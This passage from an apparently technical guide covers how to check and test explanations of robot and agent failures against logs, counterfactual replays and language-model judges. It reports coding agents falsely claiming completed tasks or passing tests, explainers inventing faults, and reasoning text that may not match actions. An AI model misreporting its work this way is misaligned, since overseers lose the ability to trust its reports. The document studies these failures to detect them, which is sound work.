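Suppose the correct explanation is "The robot halted in the corridor because the network connection failed." Removing the common words leaves robot, halted, corridor, network, connection and failed. Changing "network" to "motor" makes the explanation false and would send the engineer to the wrong part, but five of the six words still match, so the similarity is 0.83. That is higher than the study's average at two of the three levels. A correct paraphrase, "The robot stopped when it lost reception", shares only the word "robot" and scores about 0.20.

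Reversing the meaning may not lower the score at all. The formula ignores word order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" have a similarity of 1. The software the researchers used also has a standard list of common English words to ignore, which includes "not". If they used that list, adding or removing "not" made no difference to the score.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also read through the outputs for unexpected content and formats, and found one of 941 words. They didn't report checking each fact, so we can't tell from the study how often rewording introduced errors. The example they printed is accurate, and errors may well have been rare.

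Accurate wording can still mislead. In this study, a run's "cost" was the number of times the robot was unsure about a drive case and left it for the person. The reworded explanation said that one plan "costs 0" and was "cheaper", which most listeners would think referred to money. A developer should replace such labels with ordinary descriptions in the language model's input.

### One explainer per module

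HEXAR uses a separate explainer for each module. The planner and navigation explainers are language models, while the speech explainer uses the template described above. The explainer for asking people for help adapts the behaviour-tree method and has a language model reword most of the results. The pizza recommender's explainer uses LIME, a technique that ranks inputs by their influence on a decision, to find the ingredient that mattered most.

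A selector chooses one explainer for each question. If the latest plan was invalid, it picks the planner's explainer, and if a skill failed, it picks that skill's. It asks a language model to choose only when neither condition applies, so an ordinary program makes the choice for most failures.

#### How the researchers tested it

Love and colleagues created 20 situations on the TIAGo robot. Four involved planning, six navigation, eight asking for help, one speech and one pizza. In some, the researchers put obstacles in the robot's way or inserted a faulty plan. In others, a helper refused, or somebody had enabled the joystick, which overrides autonomous driving. Two of the situations involved no failure.

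The researchers ran each situation with three versions of the user's instruction, which gave 60 recordings. They then asked three questions about each recording, ranging from "What happened?" to specific ones such as "Why did it take you so long?" Each method therefore produced 180 explanations.

The table compares HEXAR's results with those of two other systems. In the first, a single language model read all the relevant logs and settings. The second was the version from the coffee errand that merged every module's explanation, with a prompt to include only the relevant information.

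| | HEXAR | Single model | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Root cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

The two competitors have almost the same overall accuracy but fail differently. Subtracting the third row from the first gives the share of explanations that named the root cause but also contained a falsehood. This share is about 25 per cent for the merged version and 7 per cent for the single model. Most of the merged version's false statements therefore accompanied a correct diagnosis. About 21 per cent of the single model's explanations contained a falsehood and did not name the root cause.

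#### Why merging found more causes but added falsehoods

The merged version always ran the explainer that suited the failure, so the correct cause was usually among the answers it combined, whereas the single model had to find that cause in raw logs. This probably explains most of the difference between 92 and 73 per cent.

But the merged version also ran the planner's explainer when the plan was sound. That explainer was a language model with a user's complaint in its prompt, and it often reported planning faults when there were none. Love and colleagues attribute most of the merged version's poor results to these nonexistent faults, one of which appeared in the charging-robot answer. The merging model couldn't reliably reject them, because a planning fault sounds relevant to almost any failed errand.

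HEXAR avoided the problem mainly by giving the same planner explainer only questions about planning, so its tendency to find a fault did much less damage. A developer who wants to merge several explanations could first have each module's explainer check whether anything in its module went wrong, and discard its answer if nothing did.

#### How far the result carries

The co-authors who graded the explanations worked independently and didn't know which method had produced each one. Blinding makes deliberate favouritism unlikely, although an explanation's style may sometimes have revealed its source.

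More seriously, the team built the explainers for the kinds of failure in the test. The speech explainer handles only one failure, the one they tested. The navigation explainer's prompt included a long list of example problems. Love and colleagues say the single model received the same information, but they describe that information as logs and settings, so the model may not have had those examples. HEXAR would probably do worse on a failure that nobody had anticipated.

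The mix of situations also helped HEXAR. The single model was competitive for planning, navigation, speech and pizza, and did poorly mainly on asking for help, which made up 8 of the 20 situations. HEXAR had a counterfactual method for that skill. Some of the 27-point difference in accuracy may therefore come from a better method for one complicated skill rather than from dividing up the explanations.

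The 180 explanations aren't independent, because each recording supplied three of them. If we count each recording once, HEXAR's 7 per cent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3 to 17 per cent. That range is still below both competitors' rates, but the study covers only one home robot with five modules.

Every method used phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters that runs on a consumer graphics card. A stronger model might find more causes in raw logs and reject more invented ones, so the 28 per cent shouldn't be taken as the error rate of current systems. The comparison is most relevant to robots that have to run their explainers locally.

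Choosing the right explainer could also be harder on other robots. HEXAR's selector was right 179 times out of 180, but according to the paper, the modules in this test depended little on one another. The rule of choosing the explainer for the skill that failed works badly if the mistake happened earlier. In the tool-hanging task, this rule would have selected the arm's explainer, although the mistake was in perception.

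### Free generation, with citations and a way to decline

None of these designs can answer every question, because users will ask about things that no template covers and new failures will occur in modules that have no explainer. A language model that reads the log freely can at least attempt an answer, and it needs no causal model or set of templates. The main arguments for using one are this flexibility and how quickly a developer can build it.

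A developer can require every factual statement to cite the log entry it came from. A program numbers the log entries, the prompt instructs the model to put an entry's number after each claim, and the program removes any claim that has no number or cites an entry that doesn't exist. This would stop the model from reporting a person in the corridor when the log contains no detection to cite. The numbers also show the user which entries to check.

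Citations do less to prevent false causal links. In the case of the overheated motor, "I stopped because I detected a person" could cite a real detection and still be false. To catch this, the developer could require two citations for any claim containing "because", one to a record of the cause and one to a record linking that cause to the effect. A causal log would contain the second record, but most ordinary logs wouldn't.

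The other rule is that the model may decline to answer. HEXAR's one selection error shows why this is useful. The planner had left out a trip to the living room to deliver a book, and the user asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" The selector wrongly chose the navigation explainer, which replied, "I do not have enough information to answer this question." The reply didn't help with the diagnosis, but it gave nobody a reason to repair a navigation system that was working.

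A single refusal doesn't show that a model will decline reliably. In Pathak and Krishna's experiment, moving "cannot be determined" to the top of the list of answers nearly eliminated its use in some cases. Developers should therefore test the model on the same logs with and without the decisive record. A useful model declines only when the record is missing. If it answers both times, it is inventing causes or guessing. HEXAR's comparison didn't include a single model with required citations and tested refusals, so it doesn't show how much of the 28 per cent these two rules would remove.

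When the model doesn't give an explanation, the program can still use a fixed template to list the last few status changes and warnings. The user can give this list to a technician, and it contains no claim about the cause.

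## Checking each claim against the log

A developer can check an explanation from any of these designs before anyone reads it. The developer has to check each claim separately, since a single verdict on the whole answer would hide a mixture of supported and unsupported claims like the one in the coffee errand.

### From sentence to verdict

The first step is to split the explanation into claims that can each be true or false on their own. These should include the claims it takes for granted, because "I braked for a person" implies that the robot detected someone. The next step is to decide whether each claim concerns an event, a state, a time or a cause, and turn it into a query that a program can run on the log.

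| Type | Example | Query | Common trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "I saw a person" | Any detection in that interval? | A gap in the results is not an empty result |
| State | "I was holding the cup" | Gripper opening at that moment | The nearest reading may be too old |
| Time | "I stopped before the doorway" | Timestamps of both events | Two clocks may disagree |
| Cause | "I stopped because I saw someone" | Both events, their order, and a link between them | Matching records don't prove the link |

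The program then returns one of three verdicts. A claim is *supported* if a record matches it. It is *contradicted* if a record is incompatible with it, or if the module that would have reported the event ran and logged throughout but did not report it. Otherwise the verdict is *not recorded*.

A language model can split the text into claims and write the queries, but an ordinary program should run the queries and decide whether the log supports each claim, so that fluent wording can't influence the verdict. The model may miss an implied claim when it splits a sentence, so developers should test this step on sentences whose claims someone has listed by hand.

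Several recent tools check software agents in roughly this way. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) specifies the evidence that each type of claim needs. A claim about order must cite exactly two distinct events, and a claim that two sources disagree must cite both. The tool checks a claim that something happened against only the cited events, since one record can be enough to show it. To check a claim that something didn't happen, it has to search every recorded tool call.

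*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also separates claims that can be checked against the record from claims that require inspecting the finished work. For a robot, the record is enough to check "I opened the gripper over the table", but checking "the mug is on the table" requires a camera image or a person. The tool generates its statements about what happened from the recorded calls, so the agent's summary can't distort them.

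The third verdict is useful because the log contradicts some unsupported claims but can't settle others. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with their session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had only read and searched files. If the log is complete, it contradicts the implied claim that the agent ran the tests, but it doesn't show whether they would have passed. Other reports gave counts, such as 39 modified files, that nobody could check from the log.

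A "contradicted" verdict based on a missing entry is reliable only if the log is complete, and a valid signature doesn't guarantee completeness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a signed log in which every entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. The log passed verification and listed three external emails, but the mail gateway had recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. On a robot, wheel sensors can provide a similar independent check on the logged motor commands.

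### A constructed example

Suppose a user asks a robot why the mug never arrived. The robot's explainer outputs "A person stepped in front of me, so I braked, and the mug slipped." This example is constructed, and so is its log:

- At 16.2 seconds the gripper closes to 0 mm, and it stays there.
- From 17 to 41 seconds the robot drives at a steady speed.
- During the drive a person detector runs at 10 Hz and returns 240 results, all empty.

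| Claim | Type | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person stepped in front of the robot | Event | No independent record of the corridor | Not recorded |
| The robot registered a person | Event | 240 empty results | Contradicted |
| The robot braked | Event | Steady speed from 17 to 41 s | Contradicted |
| The gripper held the mug during the drive | State | Opening of 0 mm from 16.2 s | Contradicted |
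| The mug slipped after the robot braked | Time | No braking, and no mug to slip | Contradicted |
| The robot braked because of the person | Cause | Neither a detection nor braking | Contradicted |
| The mug slipped because the robot braked | Cause | Neither braking nor a mug | Contradicted |
| The mug never arrived | State | Gripper still empty at 41 s | Supported |

The log supports only the last claim, which the user's question already implied. A person may still have been in the corridor. The 240 results aren't independent evidence that it was empty, because someone outside the camera's view would be missing from all of them. But the robot can't have braked for someone it never registered. The speed record also matters, because a laser scanner or bumper could have stopped the robot without the person detector.

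The gripper reading also needs care, because a sensor stuck at zero would produce the same value. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) logs very similar evidence when a simulated arm misses a bowl. The jaws close to 4.0 mm, which could leave room for something thin, but a depth camera detects no surface between the finger pads. The nearest surface is 2.6 cm further along the approach. The log labels the jaw width as a robot reading and the depth result as a camera reading, and it labels "no object detected between the pads" as an inference from them. A checker that uses such a log should pass on the inference label so that nobody mistakes the inference for a measurement.

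The earliest fault in the mug log is therefore the empty grasp at 16.2 seconds, before the robot set off. The log doesn't show why the grasp missed.

### Two measures, and why one isn't enough

Over a set of test failures, a developer can calculate

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{causes found} = \frac{\text{failures whose root cause the explanation names}}{\text{all failures}}$$

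The mug explanation has a support of 1 in 8 and doesn't name the root cause. An explainer that always wrote "The mug never arrived" would have perfect support but name no causes. An explainer that listed every possible fault each time would name most causes but also make many false claims. Love and colleagues marked root causes and false statements separately when they graded HEXAR, which guards against both problems.

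Support has other weaknesses. An explainer can raise it by adding trivial facts, such as when the robot set off. It also treats contradicted and unrecorded claims alike, although a false cause can send an engineer to the wrong part and a missing record may be harmless. Developers should therefore also report the share of explanations with at least one contradicted claim. Finally, support depends on how finely someone splits the text into claims. Merging the two causal claims about the mug would change support from 1 in 8 to 1 in 7, so a comparison of two explainers needs the same log and the same splitting rules.

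The second measure requires someone to know the root cause. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes how reviewers can establish it when nobody planted the fault. They compare the expected result of each subtask with the recorded state and mark every mismatch as a candidate cause. Then they examine the robot's next three attempts to replan. If it missed a grasp, later grasped the object and finally failed to place it, they attribute the failure to the placement. Three reviewers worked independently, and their remaining disagreements were mostly over closely related failures, such as a bad placement and a bad grasp. An explainer that confuses those two may deserve a smaller penalty than one that names an unrelated cause, such as a passer-by.

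### Testing a causal claim

In the mug example, the causal claims are false because the alleged causes didn't occur. Causal claims are harder to judge when every event they mention is in the log, as with the overheated motor.

Timestamps can rule out some claimed causes. A cause has to come before its effect, and the delay between them should usually be plausible. If a safety rule normally halts the robot within a tenth of a second, a detection nine seconds before the stop probably didn't trigger it. But a detection at the right moment may still be a coincidence.

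A known mechanism is stronger evidence. It might be a rule in the behaviour tree or a physical effect, such as hard braking shaking a loose mug out of a gripper. The log should show that the mechanism operated on this occasion, because the robot in the overheated-motor case also had a rule to halt for people, but that rule didn't cause the halt. Logs seldom record a physical mechanism operating, and an investigator can't look for a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

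The most direct evidence for an alleged cause is a counterfactual test, which means rerunning the task without that cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that claims about why an AI agent failed need this kind of evidence, either for each case or through a method that such tests have validated. They point out that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it.

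#### Replaying the run

To test whether a detection halted the robot, a developer can feed the recorded sensor data back through the robot's software with that detection removed. This works until the robot's behaviour changes, because, as Li and colleagues note, every action by a robot changes what it observes next. If the robot would have kept driving without the detection, its camera would have shown a stretch of corridor that the recording doesn't contain.

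Even an unedited replay may not match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment for software agents in which tools failed at random. A fixed rule chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. They restored each state and compared the continuation with the original. The continuations differed in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent, although the restored states had passed an identity check.

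The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 continuations matched. Two simpler checks would have missed the problem, because five copies of each restored state always matched one another and the final result of the task never differed from the original.

A robot has hidden state that a replay may not restore, including the memory of its position filter and the temperature of its motors. A developer should therefore first replay the run without changes and check that the original behaviour returns. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a question of which reconstructed runs qualify for counterfactual analysis. None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed comes with a measured rate of agreement with the original run.

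#### Allowing for luck

A second attempt may succeed whatever the developer changes. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this with language-model agents that handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated retailer. A second model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the state before that step, applied the replacement and let the agent continue. They scored the diagnosis as

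$$\text{repair} = \frac{R - O}{k}$$

Here *R* is the number of continuations that succeeded after the replacement, and *O* is the number that succeeded after the agent's own action at the same step, with *k* = 5 continuations of each kind. *O* is a placebo count, because those runs restart the agent without correcting anything. The placebo is important because restarting the agent at a random step with its original action led to success 27.7 per cent of the time.

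In one case, an agent had paid a customer's refunds but had not sent a complete email. Seven models proposed a new email at step 43, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed the refund at step 42. This repair looked plausible but made things worse, as none of its continuations succeeded, while three of the placebo's did.

A robot developer can use the same design by rerunning the task several times with the alleged cause and several times without it. For example, all five runs with the cause might fail and all five without it succeed. If the cause made no difference, the chance that five failures among ten runs would all occur in the runs with the cause is 1 in 252.

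#### Simulation and its limits

A simulator can continue past the point where a replay has to stop, but its results are only as accurate as its physics. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's cube-stacking model was right only 70 per cent of the time on real robots, and stacking two cubes is a simple task. With a mug, the result would also depend on the handle, the friction of the glaze and how much coffee was inside. Rerunning the task on the real robot avoids this problem, but it is slow and may break the mug.

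A correct counterfactual test can also mislead when a second cause would have produced the same failure. In the overheated-motor case, the motor cut out just before the robot could react to a person. Without the overheating, the safety rule would still have stopped the robot a moment later, so a simple test would wrongly rule out overheating as the cause. Comparing the exact time of the stop in each rerun would help, as would removing both causes and then restoring them one at a time.

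Most everyday failures won't justify this much work. If the log shows that an event came before the failure and records a mechanism linking them, but nobody has tested the link, the explanation can call the event the likely cause. If the log supports only the timing, the explanation should report the two events without joining them with "because".

### Testing the explainer before use

Checking individual explanations doesn't show how often an explainer will be wrong. To estimate that, a developer needs to test it on runs with known answers, including some that are likely to make it invent a cause.

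| Change | Example with the mug | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a known fault | Move the mug 5 cm after the robot has located it | Names the missed grasp |
| Delete the decisive record | Remove the gripper readings | States that the cause is unknown |
| Plant an irrelevant record | Add a low-battery warning at 20 s | Same cause as before |
| Ask about a failure that didn't happen | "Why did you drop the mug?" after a delivery | Denies the drop |

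Each altered log needs an unaltered copy for comparison, as suggested earlier for testing refusals. The deletion also has to cover every place the same information appears. If another module wrote "grasp failed" to the text log, the answer is still there after the gripper readings are removed.

Injecting a fault can leave incidental clues to its cause. For one set of failures in Pathak and Krishna's study, an image classifier had to identify whether a container was closed, full or out of reach. It was right 99.8 per cent of the time, but only 60.5 per cent of the time from camera angles it hadn't seen in training. Moving a container out of reach had changed its position in the image, and the classifier had learned to rely on that position. The researchers therefore accept a score only if it holds up across new viewpoints and scenes, and if a classifier trained on shuffled labels does no better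 than chance. An explainer with worked examples in its prompt could pick up similar clues, so its tests should include rooms and objects that don't appear in those examples.

#### How many trials are enough

An explainer that makes no errors in 60 independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 5 per cent. If *p* is the true rate, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

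$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If no errors occur in testing, three divided by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. A developer needs about 300 trials without an error to bring that limit down to 1 per cent.

The trials must be independent, unlike HEXAR's three questions about each recording. Pooling results can also hide a high error rate on one type of test. Dividing 60 trials equally among the four tests above leaves 15 for each, and no errors in 15 trials is compatible with a true error rate of about 18 per cent. An explainer could pass all 60 trials and still invent a fault in one in six answers about successful runs.

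### When a language model is the judge

Grading hundreds of explanations by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. The judge's errors are easy to overlook. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. It called 99 per cent of the 660 runs failures. Because 596 really were failures, its accuracy must have been around 90 per cent, even though it gave nearly every run the same label.

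A better test is whether the judge gives failed runs a higher probability of failure than successful ones. Given one failed run and one successful run chosen at random, this judge did so 43 per cent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. This is probably mainly because success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite message as a failed one. The judge was fairly small, but a larger one would also have struggled to infer what the transcript didn't contain. Naagarajan and Streif cite a broader test of five judges and five prompting strategies, in which no combination exceeded 65 per cent on this measure.

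The choice of scoring method can also decide which explainer ranks first. On real recordings, Gupta and colleagues' similarity scores, language-model judge and measure of overlap in wording each put a different model first, with o4-mini leading on wording. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had GPT-5.1 score explanations from 1 to 10 and found that two other judges ranked the models in much the same order. This shows that the ranking isn't peculiar to GPT-5.1, but all three judges could be biased towards detailed answers.

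A developer can measure a judge's errors by giving it claims already known to be true or false. Let *a* be the share of true claims it accepts and *b* the share of false claims it accepts. Then

$$\text{true share supported} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - b}{a - b}$$

For example, if a judge accepts 95 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones, an explainer that scores 73 per cent has an actual support of 60 per cent. When *a* and *b* are nearly equal, as with a judge that gives almost every run the same verdict, the formula divides by almost zero and the scores are useless. The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the explainer's claims as on the test claims.

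When a sensor can settle a claim, it is usually better to have a program check it. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. Claude Code claimed to have completed the task at the end of 82.1 per cent of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9 per cent. The benchmark's automatic checks, which used only robot readings and camera measurements, agreed with human-verified labels for 97.3 per cent of grasps and 80.0 per cent of placements. The totals imply 2 errors in 74 grasps and 15 in 75 placements. Automatic checks of grasps therefore deserve more trust than automatic checks of placements.

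Checking single actions wasn't enough, though. When the researchers reported failed actions to an agent, the share of failed episodes that ended in a false claim fell only from 87.5 to 81.2 per cent. An agent can carry out every action successfully and still leave the task unfinished.

### Finding the decisive step in an agent's trace

Researchers have studied root causes most in language-model agents that work with software. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, a model has to name the agent responsible and the step where the run went wrong. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the first methods named the right step for 25.5 per cent of the runs in one half of the collection and 8.8 per cent in the other.

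Newer models do better but still miss the step about half the time or more. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models named the right step in 43 to 52 per cent of short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and in 25 to 39 per cent of long runs, which averaged 29. The percentages for long runs suggest only 28 test cases, too few to rank the models reliably. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and the models did so correctly in 57 to 82 per cent of long runs. For a robot, this would be like identifying which module failed but not when.

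Removing irrelevant material seems to help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that cuts details unrelated to the failure but keeps the context of each call. The filter raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 points, and the best combination of methods reached 50.0 per cent.

A method can also score highly without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on the data they examined. In their own collection, most agents had given up, so there was no wrong step to find and the label marked the point where they stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures, and for those the last-step rule did little better than chance. A robot developer should likewise compare a method's score with that of a simple rule such as "blame the last skill that ran".

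Labels may be the wrong standard. Canale and Soulis scored 13 models by whether their corrections worked. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate on 62 failures by 51.3 points over the placebo, although no model was significantly better than any other after adjusting for the number of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra came eighth, but it would have come first if the researchers had scored agreement with the step the other models chose most often.

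Even when correcting a step makes the run succeed, that step isn't always the root cause, because a late repair can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier. Repeating a diagnosis can also give a different answer. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step 74 per cent of the time. Running an explainer several times on one log is an easy way to find such cases, though a consistent answer can still be wrong.

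### What to do with each verdict

If the log contradicts a claim, the program should remove that claim and any others that depend on it. Deleting only the person from the mug explanation would leave "I braked, and the mug slipped", which is still false. The developer should keep the deleted text, since repeated false claims of the same kind point to a fault in the prompt or a gap in the log.

The model can then try again, but it needs to see the record that contradicts its explanation. Without that record, it may repeat the explanation, as Qwen3.8-27B did when Sun and colleagues had it write and revise programs for a simulated robot arm. In one task the gripper closed on air beside a drawer handle. The model wrongly concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked, then applied this diagnosis to a second task with the same drawer. On seven tasks where the model had failed every test at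 first, the researchers removed or rewrote such claims in its notes and told it to try three different strategies. It succeeded in only 9 of 350 tests because it kept returning to the same explanation.

When the model had a log of measured outcomes, such as the jaw opening after each grasp, it wrongly judged an average of 8.5 out of 60 tasks impossible, down from 19.5. Sun and colleagues also changed the rule for saving lessons from earlier tasks, so the log may account for only part of the drop.

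If a claim is not recorded, the program can delete it or state plainly that the log doesn't settle it. A missing cause may justify checking another sensor or asking someone who was there. Pathak and Krishna work out when a question is worthwhile. They set the cost of a correct repair at 1 and of a question at 3, and a wrong repair adds 10. They also assume that the person gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, an unhelpful one 15 per cent and a wrong one 5 per cent. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the expected costs are

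$$\text{act} = 11 - 10p \qquad \text{ask} = 6 - 1.5p$$

Asking is cheaper when *p* is below about 0.59. The value of *p* should come from tests like those above, not from the model's stated confidence.

Supported claims can go to the user with the records behind them. People can't be relied on to notice false claims by themselves, and a visible record gives them something to check the claim against. The record should be short and readable, because plots of every raw sensor reading didn't help people diagnose failures in the RONAR study. For the mug, the explanation could read: "The mug never arrived because I wasn't holding it. My gripper closed completely at 16.2 seconds, before I set off. I don't know why it missed the mug." Below it, the screen could show the gripper reading and the camera image from that moment. To explain a miss like this next time, the developer would have to log where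 the robot estimated the mug to be.

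## When one neural network makes the robot's decisions

In the mug example, 240 empty detector results contradicted the claim that the robot had detected a person. Some robots have no separate detector whose results can be logged. A vision-language-action model is one neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, such as changes in a gripper's position or points along a car's path. Its log holds images, instructions and movements, but no detection, plan or rule that a person could read.

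A checker can still judge claims about what happened. Wheel speeds show whether the robot braked, and the gripper reading shows whether it held the mug. But if the robot explains, "I braked because I saw a person," the saved image may show a person, yet nothing in the log shows whether the network responded to the person or to the door behind them. The checker would mark the causal claim "not recorded" on every run, however much data the robot stored.

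Testing the cause of a single decision is easier than before, though. A developer can paint the person out of the saved image, run the network again on that frame and compare the two movements. This avoids having to predict what the camera would have seen next, which is where replays of whole runs go wrong. The log must contain all the network's inputs (the resized images, the instruction and the joint readings), the network's version and, if it samples its movements, the random seed. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that repeated runs of their simulated robot arm matched byte for byte, so exact replay is possible in at least some systems.

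### Models that write before they move

Some of these networks produce text before each movement, which looks like the missing record of why the robot moved as it did. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, called embodied chain of thought. The network restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current step, names a direction such as "move left", and gives the image positions of the gripper and nearby objects before outputting the movement. This takes about 350 tokens per decision, compared with 7 for the movement alone.

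The text raised the success rate on a real robot arm from 44 to 66 per cent with a familiar camera view and from 30 to 64 per cent with an unfamiliar one. It also helped diagnose failures. When the arm failed to pick up a screwdriver, for example, the text showed that the network had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver.

But the network learned to write this text from explanations that other programs had added to recordings of people steering the arm. One program worked out each "move" label from where the arm went over the next four time steps, and a language model wrote a short reason for that movement. Nobody recorded the operators' own reasons, so the training text consisted of plausible rationalisations. A network could learn to write more of them without using them to choose its movements. Zawalski and colleagues warn that their model could write one plan and carry out another, although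 they found that the text and the movements often agreed.

### Whether the text steers the movement

Let *x* be everything the network receives, *c* the text and *a* the movement. The network produces the text first and then the movement:

$$p(a, c \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(a \mid c, x)$$

The images are part of *x*, which appears in both factors, so the network can pick a movement directly from the images, whatever the text contains. The text influences the movement if *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*) changes with the text, and otherwise only accompanies it.

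Researchers have four main ways to tell these possibilities apart.

| Test | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the text and keep the images | Whether the meaning affects the movement | Any change of wording may disturb the network |
| Remove the text | Whether the network needs some text | The network may never have met an empty text in training |
| Compare the stated plan with the movement | Whether the text describes the movement | The images or instruction may have produced both |
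| Remove a named object from the images | Whether the text and movement respond to it | The edit may disturb something else |

Zawalski and colleagues ran an early version of the editing test. On three hard tasks, a person could interrupt the robot once per run with advice such as where the screwdriver was, and ChatGPT rewrote the network's reasoning text to match. Success rose from 32 to 80 per cent. Networks without reasoning text received the same kind of advice through their instruction and improved less. The rewritten text clearly affected the movements, but it also contained new information from a person, so the result doesn't show that the network's own text had caused the original mistakes.

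#### A robot arm that partly follows its text

Trinh and colleagues separated the text from the instruction more cleanly. They used DeepThinkVLA, a network that writes a new text before every ten simulated steps, on ten tabletop tasks set in the same scene. All ten tasks were possible in that scene, so only language could identify the right one. A program replaced object names consistently, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row below covers 600 runs, and success always means completing the original task.

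| Instruction | Text used to choose the movement | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The network's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The network's own, with object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ mainly in the text. The correct text raised success by 47.8 points and helped on all ten tasks. If the text only accompanied the movement without affecting it, changing the text should have made no difference.

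The text had limited influence, however. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that the correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it fell 38 points short. The second row matters more for anyone who reads the text as an explanation, because the robot completed the right task in about three-quarters of runs even though the text named the wrong objects. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene did more to determine the goal, wrong names lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. The text seems to matter most when the images leave the goal open.

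These results come from one fairly small network in simulation. The network also received the edited texts in a slightly different way from its own, with some formatting markers doubled, and nobody measured how that alone affects success. Other networks may depend more on their text. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave a network called GraspVLA the reasoning text for one task and the instruction for another. The network carried out the task in the text in 94.2 per cent of trials and the task in the instruction in none.

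#### Four driving models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text that four driving models produce. Two of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5, write one sentence linking a cause to a decision, such as nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. A second component then generates the car's path.

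The researchers kept the camera images fixed and measured how far each edit moved the planned path. Because a network may react to any new wording, they also had a language model paraphrase the original text, and subtracted the movement that the paraphrase caused. The table gives the average shift in metres after that subtraction. The last column gives the shift when the researchers blanked the cameras instead.

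| Model | Text removed | Meaningless filler | Different decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

(The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes.)

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with text that gave a different decision. For ORION, changing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. This is less surprising because ORION's path planner receives an internal summary from the language model instead of the text itself.

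Alpamayo-1.5 did the opposite. Removing its text moved the path by half a centimetre more than a paraphrase did, while changing the decision moved it by 64 centimetres. A researcher who had only removed the text would have concluded that it didn't matter to Alpamayo-1.5, and would have overestimated how much AutoVLA depends on the meaning of its text.

Even 64 centimetres is a small change. A car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 50 metres in five seconds, but stops after about 17 metres if it brakes steadily at 3 metres per second squared. If the text fully controlled the path, replacing "stop" with "keep going" could move the endpoint by tens of metres. Across all the changed decisions, Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint moved by an average of 2.1 metres. Many of the edits changed direction instead of speed, which would move the endpoint less, but the images probably influenced the path more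 than the text did.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more negative result for Alpamayo-1.5. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible actions, the path never changed. However, they tried this on only one scene, while Manalu and colleagues used 349 recorded driving events. A result from one scene shows that the text can be irrelevant to a particular decision, but not that it always is.

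Some researchers instead train one network with reasoning text and another without it, then compare how well they drive. Manalu and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show whether a particular network uses its text. For example, learning to write about object positions might improve how a network processes images, even if its movements never depend on the text it writes.

#### Removing what the text names

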